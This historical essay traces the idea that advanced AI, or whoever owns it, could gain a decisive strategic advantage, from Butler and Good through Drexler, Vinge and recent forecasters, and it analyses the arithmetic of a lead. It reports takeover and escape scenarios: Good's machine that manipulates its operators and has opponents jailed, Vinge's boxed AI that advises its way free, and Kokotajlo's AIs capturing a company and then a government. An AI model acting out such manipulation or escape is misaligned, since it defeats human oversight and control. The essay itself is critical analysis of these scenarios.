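# The history of the idea that advanced AI could win a decisive strategic advantage

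## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the phrase that meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but the idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would soon lead to machines far more intelligent than people. People now worry that an advanced AI system could take control of the world away from humanity, or that a government, a company or a smaller group could use such a system to overpower everyone else. Those who want the United States to build the most capable AI before China does often give the second worry as their reason.

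Both worries need the same argument to work. It has four steps:

1. An AI system, or whoever owns it, gets ahead of everyone else in capability.
2. The lead grows faster than rivals can copy, steal or rediscover what produced it.
3. The leader turns its capability into economic or military power.
4. The leader uses that power to subdue its rivals, or at least to stop them from catching up.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) documents nearly this whole chain in statements by AI executives and policy writers. In the view it describes, the first actor to automate AI research widens its lead because its systems speed up the work on their own successors. Those systems also design new weapons, which let the leader disarm its opponents quickly and with little loss to itself.

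Each step depends on the ones before it, so the argument fails if any step fails. Suppose someone gives each step an 80% chance of holding, provided the earlier steps have held. The chance that all four hold is then 41%. At 50% per step, it is 6%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how two people can agree about most of the argument and still reach very different estimates. AI could be dangerous even if the argument fails. The EA Forum's topic page *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, and a system could wreck a civilisation without ever being able to rule it.

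### Where the chain can break

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that there is any single threshold, such as human-level AI, that guarantees victory to whoever crosses it first. If capability levels were numbered, a system at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but have no decisive edge over a rival at level 29. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) makes the same point, that dominance usually depends on the size of the lead over rivals and that a small lead is usually not enough. If that is right, being first matters very little by itself, and the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the lead grows.

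The gap won't grow if rivals can keep up. They can read published research, hire the leader's staff, train their own model on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation), or steal the model outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies cannot yet prevent a capable state from stealing a model. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes the assumption that a temporary lead in speed becomes a permanent advantage. It cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the American lead over China's best model at 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025. A gap in test scores is a crude measure of strategic advantage, but this is at least one case of a lead shrinking when the argument needs it to grow.

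A leader far ahead in software could also struggle to use that lead, because weapons need factories, materials and field trials. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, treat disagreement about how fast AI capability spreads into the economy as separate from disagreement about how soon it arrives. Someone can expect human-level AI within a few years and still expect decades of regulation, reorganisation and building before it changes the balance between countries. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a military advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it undermines that country's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

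Finally, the holder of such an advantage may choose not to use it. For several years, only the United States had atomic bombs, and although some of its senior officers argued for a preventive war, it never launched one. Writers disagree about whether the definition should include willingness to act. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose posts recur in the later debate, counts a faction as having the advantage even if it is too cautious or too ethical to use it. The blog essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* is stricter and requires plausible political will as well as ability. Under that test, a disease that would kill 99% of humanity might count as a decisive strategic advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy.

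### Two kinds of holder

The "leader" in the four steps could be an AI system that dominates humanity, including its own makers, or a group of people or a state that uses AI to dominate other people. Bostrom (2005) allowed for both in an early note, *What is a Singleton?*. He imagined a state, an elite group or an individual obtaining a decisive technological advantage, and elsewhere in the note a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. Much of the later history of the idea is a shift of attention from one of these kinds of leader to the other.

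Amadori and colleagues give the two versions separate names. The "dominance doctrine" has the first actor to build superintelligence overpowering its rivals, and the "extinction doctrine" has humanity losing control of the superintelligence. Believers in both expect roughly the same pace of progress and roughly the same enormous capabilities. They part over whether the operators can keep the system under control. (A third camp, the "replacement doctrine", expects AI to take over a great deal of human work without giving anyone the military means to prevail over everyone else, so its members reject the conversion step and the question of the holder hardly arises.)

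An argument that a state could win a decisive strategic advantage can also be a reason to think its AI would win it instead. A state that wants the advantage has to move fast and hand its AI a great deal of research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that systems built this way may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend, and may seize power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very rapid self-improvement is the condition most favorable to one country getting decisively ahead, and also the one in which that country is most likely to lose control of what it has built. Anyone who uses the speed of AI progress to argue for national dominance therefore needs to explain how the nation would keep control of its AI.

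*Superintelligent takeover*, in Dialogue Review, relates Bostrom's argument that many of the things that restrain people from exploiting a decisive advantage may not restrain an AI. For example, few people would stake everything they own on even odds of doubling it, but an AI that values outcomes differently might.

Some scenarios mix human and AI control. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) thought that an unaligned AI inside the leading project might take over the world, but did not expect a human group to do so. He thought a project that had aligned its AI might be able to take over but refrain. He later described a scenario in which AIs gain control of the company that built or bought them, and the company then gains control of the American government through lobbying and activism, so that for some time humans would appear to outsiders to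 hold the advantage.

### Takeoff, poles and lag

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration: fast takes minutes to days, moderate takes months to years, and slow takes decades to centuries. Later writers have used the labels differently, so two people who both expect a slow takeoff may mean very different lengths of time. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* calls a takeoff of months to years "slow". Kokotajlo's "soft takeoff", an idea he took from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is something like the Industrial Revolution run ten to a hundred times faster.

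A *local takeoff* is one in which a single project gets far ahead of the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson, who finds the idea implausible, described its extreme form in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reprints in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In his description, a small team with tiny resources finds a powerful innovation in AI design, its system becomes better than the whole outside world at innovating or stealing, and within days to months it outweighs the world economy. A takeoff could also be very fast without being local, if it happened in twenty places at once.

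An outcome is *unipolar* if one agent holds power at the top and *multipolar* if several do. Bostrom calls the unipolar arrangement a *singleton*, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton need not come from conquest, since a democratic world republic would count as one. A decisive strategic advantage is one way to reach a singleton, and there may be others.

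*Lag* is the time between the first actor achieving a capability and the second achieving it. The same interval is the first actor's *lead*.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Much of the dispute turns on a short calculation. Suppose that capability doubles every *d*, for the leader and the rival alike, and that the rival follows the leader's path at a distance of *L* in time. The leader has then completed *L*/*d* doublings that the rival still has to make, and the ratio between them is

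2^(*L*/*d*).

The table applies the formula to a six-month lead. Its last column gives the lead needed for a 10,000-fold ratio, which takes a little over 13 doublings.

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in six months | Leader's capability relative to rival's | Lead needed for a 10,000-fold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| year | 0.5 | 1.4 times | 13 years |
| three months | 2 | 4 times | 3.3 years |
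| month | 6 | 64 times | 13 months |
| week | 26 | about 67 million times | 13 weeks |

The expected speed of takeoff matters so much in arguments about decisive advantage because it determines how far behind a six-month lag leaves a rival. The gap is small if the technology improves yearly, but if its capability doubles every week, the rival is 26 doublings behind.

The arithmetic is sound, but it leaves out most of what people disagree about. For one thing, the ratio doesn't grow while *d* stays constant. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which revisits his 2019 argument. The distance between the cars increases, but a car that entered three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top. The ratio grows only if doublings come faster and faster, or if the rival doubles more slowly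 than the leader.

The bottom row also assumes 26 consecutive weekly doublings. A leader that doubled monthly for five months and weekly for only the last four weeks would be nine doublings ahead, or 512 times rather than 67 million. Whether progress could speed up like this is an open question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with fixed computing hardware and human labour, and the acceleration occurred in 49% of simulation runs. That result doesn't address whether one project could keep the acceleration to itself. Progress is also constrained by the time it takes for better AI to improve AI research and for that research to produce better AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't become infinite within a finite time unless this interval rapidly approaches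 zero, though growth can still be faster than exponential if the interval is fixed. Any slow step in the loop, such as a long training run or a physical experiment, therefore directly affects how short *d* can get.

Copying is the most serious problem for the formula because it changes *L*, the lead in time. Kokotajlo came to think that in 2019 he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 30 ideas a year, the lag is three years. If general progress speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 300 a year, the lag is less than four months. So when most progress comes from ideas available to everyone, faster progress shortens the lag. In the limiting case, *L* falls in proportion to the doubling time, *d*, and the ratio between leader and rival stays the same. For example, a six-month lead with yearly doubling becomes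 a lead of three and a half days with weekly doubling, and the leader is 1.4 times ahead in both cases.

Theft has a similar effect. If capability doubles weekly, a rival that steals the leader's current model every four weeks, and has the skill and hardware to run it, is never much more than four doublings behind, which is a factor of 16. The best reply to this is in Kokotajlo's 2019 post. Leaks and spying pass through human institutions, and he saw no reason for those to run ten or a hundred times faster just because research does. If he is right, *L* stays roughly where it was while *d* falls, and the leader's advantage grows again, roughly as in the table's lower rows. In his review he still thought this would matter, but wasn't sure it would be enough. I think the sources suggest that the main question is whether lags shrink as fast as doubling times do.

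Even a correct capability ratio doesn't measure relative power, partly because its meaning depends on what is doubling. If it is the number of AI workers that a given stock of chips can run, a ratio of 64 means 64 times as many workers, not workers who are 64 times as clever. Inferring the world's balance of power from that ratio is harder still. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants discussed the estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought the requirement too strong, since a project could aim at a narrow target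 such as the armed forces, or steal what others produce. Both points seem fair. The ratio needed for a decisive advantage depends on what the leader attacks and how well the defenders have prepared, so it can't be calculated from a doubling time.

Versions of the claim differ mainly on who would hold the advantage (a machine, a company or a state) and on whether the lead would come from a single insight, more hardware, or AI systems that do the research themselves. They also differ on how fast the lead would grow compared with how fast others could follow, and on how it would become power over people who would resist.

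## The ultraintelligent machine and the first claims of machine domination, 1863 to 1974

The first people to predict that machines would rule expected machines as a whole to overtake humanity, and did not imagine anyone winning a race.

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from Samuel Butler, an English settler who had recently got hold of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest forms of mechanical life. He expected machines one day to hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", in a passage reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI. He thought this would take ages, and that people would bring it about by making their machines more and more self-regulating. His remedy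 was to destroy every machine. In his account machines collectively overtake all of humanity, so it doesn't matter who builds a particular machine first.

In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann observed that an automaton that builds other automata will ordinarily build simpler ones, but that above some minimum level of complexity it could reproduce itself or even construct something "higher". Lecturing at the University of Illinois a year later, he spoke of a "critical size" beyond which the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he wanted a logical theory of life, and the threshold was the minimum complexity at which evolution by natural selection could start. He wasn't forecasting machine rule, but he gave later writers the idea that, past a certain point, each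 improvement could lead to further improvement.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He pointed to *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler had reused the ideas of his letter. Turing gave only brief reasons for expecting the change to be quick: machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He didn't explain how they would take control, or whom they would take it from first.

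### Good's argument, premise by premise

I. J. Good had worked with Turing on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the war. His IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), was mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. At the end, he wrote that once someone had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He doubted that any mechanical brain would be much use until it was near "the critical size", a phrase von Neumann had used ten years before, so he expected the transition from no very good machine to "a great many exceedingly good ones" to be very short. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

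His best-known version came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made four claims in a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
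4. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's claim about design follows almost automatically from his definition, since a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity also beats them at designing machines. It is harder to tell whether anyone can build such a machine, and here Good relied on a guess about cost. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked on television that there was no need to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if a machine of ordinary human intelligence were possible, twice the money would probably buy ultraintelligence.

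Good had worked towards this idea in 1962, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but a small percentage increase from there would reach "the baby Newton and better". People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good considered that intelligence might have a ceiling, and wondered in a note whether a brain with too many neurons might become "mentally unbalanced", as firms and countries can grow too large to organise. He still thought it "odds on" that machines would meet no ceiling. He offered no measurements to support this, and there was hardly anything to measure in the early 1960s.

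A machine could also surpass any one person without surpassing everyone working together. Large teams design computers, using tools and results from thousands of other people, so a machine cleverer than the best engineer might still make slower progress than the whole industry, unless it was much cleverer or its owners ran many copies. Good may have intended "far surpass" to cover this, but he didn't discuss it.

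The explosion doesn't follow from the design claim alone, either. Suppose that each generation of machine is 50% better at design than the one before. After ten generations, the latest is about 58 times as good as the first. Now suppose that improvements get harder to find, so that the gains halve each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it could, but no machine is ever more than about 2.4 times as good as the first. Whether there is an explosion depends on how quickly the machines get better at design compared with how quickly improvements get harder to find. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he didn't address this. Each new design must also be turned into a working machine, and he gave no estimate of how long that would take.

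He spent more time on a stranger objection, that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. In that case, he suggested, the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. His argument therefore covers self-improvement as well as the design of successors.

People who quote the passage usually leave out the proviso about docility, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat noticed while researching a book on AI. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from that book, he takes the proviso to mean that people would not know how to control the machine unless it told them. If so, they would have to depend on its good will before they had any way of securing it. Good had said in his 1959 lecture that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", and he expected either a Utopia or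 the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. None of his papers from these years explains how to give a machine such an aim.

### Survival, value and dates

Given those doubts, the first sentence of the 1965 paper is surprising: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good barely defended this claim. He wrote that such a machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the problems it created as well as those already due to "microbes and men". He didn't say which of those problems threatened human survival, or why people couldn't solve them without the machine.

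Good was partly joking when he estimated the machine's value. Someone had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at no less than 100,000 million pounds. Good proposed a "megakeynes", a million times as much, for an ultraintelligent machine, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the machine might do that much harm instead. He doubted that funders would offer more than about a millikeynes, or £100 million.

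His predicted dates varied. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of one and a half, or roughly 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. By 1965 he said that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. No such machine appeared in time. The missed dates suggest he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but they aren't evidence about what would happen after someone built one.

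### Good's missing rivals

Good's 1965 paper compares the machine only with people. He mentioned no competing project and no lead measured in months or years, and he didn't explain how an intelligent machine would get its way against people who resisted it. The paper therefore covers only part of the case for a decisive strategic advantage. It gives a reason to think that machines could pull far ahead of humanity, but not that one machine or its owner would pull far ahead of the rest.

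Three years earlier, Good had written that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines might meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this "a possible route to world government". He thought there should sooner or later be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because separate machines might come into conflict. This is close to what Bostrom later called a singleton, but Good's machines reach it by merging, without either side defeating the other. He did not explain why the machines would agree to merge, or why America and Russia would let them.

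In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good first described in some detail how a machine might gain power. He proposed an association to study the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In the passages that Muehlhauser reprints, he answered the suggestion that operators could simply switch off the power by arguing that the machine could recommend who should operate it. It could choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and recommend that they be well paid. Then it could replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

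At the start of this story the machine has no weapons or robots and can only give advice, which people follow. This is the story's weak point, because it works only if people already trust the machine with appointments and fail to notice where its recommendations lead. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines as they should that of politicians. The takeover happens inside the country that runs the machine. Good also mentions a scheme for "press-button peace" between countries through computerised international cooperation, so he still hoped that rivals would cooperate.

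Good seems to have given up that hope. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Barrat, who got a copy from Good's assistant, quotes it. Good wrote that the sentence about survival came from the Cold War and that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, so no country would win. The biography was playful and unpublished, so it may not reflect a settled view.

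### Cade, Colossus and the Cold War

In 1966, a year after Good's paper, C. Maxwell Cade claimed that a machine could win control of the world for one country. The passage, which Muehlhauser quotes, probably comes from Cade's non-fiction book *Other Worlds Than Ours*. Cade argued that building a machine of superhuman intelligence would take a major national effort, and that a nation that had paid for one would want to use it fully, which meant letting it make major decisions of national policy. If the government restricted the machine's information, the machine would make worse decisions, but without restrictions the government would in effect be surrendering the country to it.

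Cade thought governments would accept that bargain because a nation led by "a superior, unemotional intelligence" would "quickly rise to a position of world domination". He believed that prospect alone guaranteed that someone would eventually build the machine, if not in the West then in a country more used to dictatorship. The other major nations would have to hand control to "mechanical ministers" of their own or accept domination by those that had. The process would end with "a single supreme central authority" over the whole Earth.

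Cade therefore had most of what Good lacked, namely rival states, a prize for getting ahead and a reason for the others to follow. He also saw that the winning nation might not control its own victory, since it wins by obeying its machine. But the passage doesn't describe an intelligence explosion, and the advantage seems to come entirely from better political and economic decisions. It is hard to see how these alone would overpower a country with nuclear missiles. Cade's last step is also weak, because if other nations can install mechanical ministers too, the result might be several machine-led powers of similar strength. His single authority required the first nation to have a lead that the others could not make up, and he gave no reason to expect one.

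Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, also from 1966, deals with both problems. The American government gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles, and the machine discovers that the Soviet Union has built a counterpart. The two computers link up, much as Good had imagined, and then rule by threatening to fire the missiles. Jones didn't have to explain how intelligence turns into military power, because the politicians hand over the weapons at the start, and he didn't need one machine to stay ahead of the other. The novel illustrates how machines could come to rule the world without either country gaining a lasting lead, though as fiction it isn't evidence that this would happen.

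These works date from a time when two states dominated world politics and each feared that the other would get the next weapon first. The American monopoly on atomic bombs had ended in 1949. Good gave one of the talks that his 1965 paper drew on in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. Computers were rare and expensive, and Good thought that simulating all the neurons of a human brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. It was natural to assume that only a great power could build such a machine, and that the other great power would be trying to build one too.

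Good's argument remained in use after Cade's. In *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's claim that human survival may depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but allowed in the same sentence that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant. Muehlhauser's extract does not mention competing nations. Lukasiewicz thought it unlikely that "a merely intelligent man" could predict what such a machine would do, though he found the temptation to speculate irresistible.

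## Futurists on machine supremacy and sudden military leads, 1983 to 2000

Between 1983 and 2000, a handful of engineers, roboticists and science-fiction writers developed two different ideas about machines and power. The first was that machines would displace humanity by outcompeting it, which could happen without any particular machine, company or country winning. The second was that one actor would gain a sudden lead and could then overpower everyone else, even if its machines were good only at engineering. Later writers often combined the two into an AI that outcompetes humanity and gains a lead over every rival, but most books from this period argue for only one.

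### Displacement by competition

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that culture evolves much faster than genes and would no longer need human bodies once machines could maintain and reproduce themselves. In *Robot* (1999) he argued that fully automated firms would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, bidding up prices until people couldn't afford to live. The firms would remain rivals throughout, and people would lose out as a side effect of their competition. He compared this to what happened to South American marsupials when North American mammals arrived across the Isthmus of Panama. He thought governments could hold the process off by taxing the robot firms to support people.

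*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) also describes how uneven machine abilities were. Moravec's university had two desk-sized computers that played chess as well as the top 100 players in the world if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was still complex and unreliable. If reasoning is that much easier for machines than perceiving and acting, a machine could out-think everyone and still depend on people to act for it.

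Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made a simpler argument in *March of the Machines* (1997). He reasoned that humans dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent creatures on it, so more intelligent machines will dominate humans. But humans also dominate because they cooperate in huge numbers and have hands, and Warwick's comparison between species doesn't show that intelligence would be enough without these advantages.

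Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build an artificial brain in Japan, expected a war between humans. One camp, the "Cosmists", would want to build godlike machines. The other, the "Terrans", would think the risk to humanity too great and would attack to stop them. De Garis thought such a war, fought with late 21st-century weapons, would kill billions. His scenario resembles an arms race, because the Terrans have to attack before the Cosmists finish or lose the chance.

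In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that humans and machines would gradually merge, without either conquering the other. He expected computing to keep getting cheaper at an accelerating rate, and people to adopt brain implants and eventually copy their minds into computers. By 2099, he predicted, there would be no clear distinction between humans and machines.

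Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, replied to Kurzweil and Moravec in the April 2000 *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He wrote about robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology, all of which might copy themselves. He thought that misusing these technologies might take only knowledge, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons need, so a small group could cause enormous destruction. This is nearly the opposite of a decisive strategic advantage, because power spreads to many people and none of them can rule. Joy wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous research. A response in *The Invisible Future* objected that remedies such as individual scientists refusing to do the work looked weak next to the threat, and that Joy had left out broader social responses.

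### Drexler's assemblers

Joy took much of his account of nanotechnology from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who had drawn a very different political conclusion from it. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was the first work to set out in detail how a technical breakthrough could quickly give one state military superiority over all others.

The argument starts with the *assembler*, a hypothetical molecular machine that would build things by placing atoms one group at a time. Drexler pointed to the ribosome, which makes proteins in living cells, as proof that programmable molecular machines are possible. An assembler could also build another assembler. In his example, a replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there are more than 68 billion replicators, and after two days they would outweigh the Earth if raw materials didn't run out long before then.

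Drexler also thought that engineers could design products for assemblers before anyone had built one, because the relevant laws of physics were already known. He called this "design-ahead". The first state with a working assembler might therefore already have plans for new weapons. He expected AI to speed up the design work and to help build better AI systems. An automated engineer working a million times faster than a human one could do a year's work in about ten seconds.

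Putting these together, Drexler concluded that a state that made the assembler breakthrough could "rapidly create a decisive military force". His account addresses how a lead in intelligence becomes power over people who resist, which Good and Cade had left open. In it, the breakthrough is itself a way of manufacturing things, so the leader doesn't have to wait for factories.

### Who should lead

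Drexler considered the possible policies in turn and found problems with nearly all of them. He thought attempts to stop the research through personal refusal, local bans, treaties or world conquest would fail. An all-out secret effort by the democracies would also fail, because it would involve too many people for too many years to stay secret. The Soviet Union would find out, might fear a "subtle but decisive weapon", and might attack while it still could.

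Drexler saw a balance of power as no better. In the past a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but with fast replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal". Sharing the technology with the Soviets would give both sides equal power without making either safe. He compared them to two frightened gunmen with their weapons drawn, either of whom could remove the threat by shooting first.

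He therefore wanted the democracies to keep their lead while being as unthreatening as possible. The lead should be large enough for them to be careful, because people who thought they were about to lose the race might panic. The democracies would keep the first assemblers in sealed laboratories, keep the details secret, and use the time to build *active shields*, his term for automated defences that couldn't be used to attack. One example was a system in space that would fire only at massive flights of missiles, whoever had launched them, and would take no daily orders from any general.

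The plan depends on the Soviets believing that the democracies would not threaten them. Drexler thought that if the democracies were strong and didn't threaten any government's control of its own territory, their opponents would "presumably see no advantage in attacking". But by his own account, the leading side would soon be able to disarm the other, so the weaker side would have to rely on the leader's good intentions. He saw this problem and hoped that open institutions with stable aims, perhaps with a role for the Soviets, would reassure them somewhat. He said much less about why the democracies would stay ahead, beyond noting that they led in software and biotechnology in 1986.

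The imagined rivals soon changed. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a 1991 book that Drexler wrote with two co-authors, describes a scenario in which Japan leads a nanotechnology race, a hostile Europe is second, and the United States is trailing but accelerating. In the scenario, strategists who play out the possible wars are shaken because they keep finding new strategies that a technologically superior power could use.

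### Gubrud's objection

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, accepted most of Drexler's physics but not his picture of a single leader. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) thought that a country with a big enough lead in molecular manufacturing could probably disarm all its rivals, perhaps with few casualties, but he didn't think it plausible that any country would ever have such a lead.

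His main reason was cost. The earlier a country wants the technology, the more it has to spend, so even a lead of a few years would be very expensive. Countries that couldn't afford a crash programme might still develop it soon after. He expected a race to begin once assemblers seemed to be about five years away, with the United States, Japan and Europe in front and Russia, China, India and Israel among those joining. A country that got ahead would have at most a few years to use its advantage. During that time its rivals would still have nuclear weapons, and its own politicians might not have the nerve to attack.

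Gubrud was no more optimistic than Drexler, however, because he thought a contest between equals would be unstable. If replicators double every fifteen minutes, a country that starts its military build-up fifteen minutes late has about half its rival's forces, and one that starts an hour late has a sixteenth. The gap closes when both sides run out of matter and energy, which might take a few hours or a day. Whoever is ahead therefore has a short time to attack, and both sides know this. After the build-up, the two sides' forces would be mixed together in the oceans and in space, where a simultaneous surprise attack would have a large advantage.

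Drexler's remark about a single day doesn't clearly separate the lag in inventing the assembler from the lag in production. A country that hasn't invented the assembler may be years behind, and it can do little about that in a day. A country that has one may be only hours behind in production, and it can catch up if it survives those hours. Hours matter only between countries that already have the technology, so Drexler's single day doesn't show that the first inventor would win, which depends on how long the others take to invent it. Gubrud's guess of a few years seems reasonable, but he had no data on the cost of a technology that didn't exist.

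He also called the mere fear of a decisive lead the most compelling reason to expect a nanotechnology arms race. A country might join the race even if it doesn't believe its rival will get such a lead, because it is unwilling to take the chance.

### Vinge and the 1998 debate

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, began writing about runaway machine intelligence in a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine. His best-known account was a talk at a NASA symposium ten years later. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from close links between people and computers, or from biology. He expected Good's intelligence explosion to follow, and called the resulting break in history "the Singularity".

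Vinge argued that nobody could stop advances in automation because each one gives such an economic and military advantage that a country which bans them only ensures that "someone else will get them first". Cade had made a similar argument in 1966, but he expected the winning country to dominate the world, whereas Vinge thought the machines would not be anyone's tool.

Vinge therefore disagreed with Drexler, who thought people could confine such systems and use their results safely. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with helpful advice that would also set them free. He also didn't think built-in rules would help, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, and competitors would prefer machines without them.

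In 1998 Robin Hanson sought more critical scrutiny of these ideas. He invited comments from 34 people and received 13, according to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Two weeks of open debate followed that September on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. In the selected posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge briefly classified the possible outcomes as no Singularity, a "hard takeoff" or a "soft takeoff". He didn't say how long either kind of takeoff would last, but he thought AI had a high chance of producing a hard one.

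Vinge then ranked the possibilities, while calling it foolish to bet:

1. A very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", meaning intelligence spread over a great many small connected processors.
2. No Singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.
3. Tied for third place, the amplification of human intelligence and "Metaman", a gradual merging of people and machines into something like a global organism.

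The first of these is a fast takeoff that isn't local, since no single project would own processors all over the world.

Hanson disputed the link between faster thinking and faster progress. Economic growth had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years, although the speed of human brains hadn't changed. Computers had become vastly faster over the last century, yet growth had hardly changed. The programmer Hal Finney replied that there might be a threshold, and that computers still supplied too little of the world's thinking power to matter. Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would be about two years. At that rate, a six-month lead would make the leader only 1.2 times as capable as its rival.

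Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on AI, described a model in which human-level computers take two years to double their own speed, then one year, then six months, so that their speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson replied that computer hardware hadn't improved faster in proportion to the number of people working on it, and that doubling their number next year wouldn't halve hardware's doubling time. Yudkowsky said he had meant the model only as an illustration of positive feedback. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and that this had produced exponential growth but no explosion.

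Hanson's history is good evidence against a simple rule that faster processors mean faster growth. It is weaker evidence about machines that replace researchers, because no such machines existed yet. Hanson also didn't rule out much faster growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he estimated that the world economy might switch to a faster mode of growth in about a century and a half. Participants in the debate mostly discussed speed and gave little attention to who would be ahead, although Nick Bostrom was already writing about that question, and one participant joked that a coin flip had confirmed his "singleton thesis".

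### What failed on timing

In the early 2000s, supercomputers passed the speed Moravec had equated with a human brain, several years before his date of 2010, but they didn't think like people. The general-purpose household robots he expected around 2010 didn't arrive. Kurzweil wrongly predicted that people would create most text by speaking to computers by 2009. He also expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2019, but a graphics card at roughly that price at that time had about a thousandth of the speed he said was needed. The period in which Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to emerge runs until 2030.

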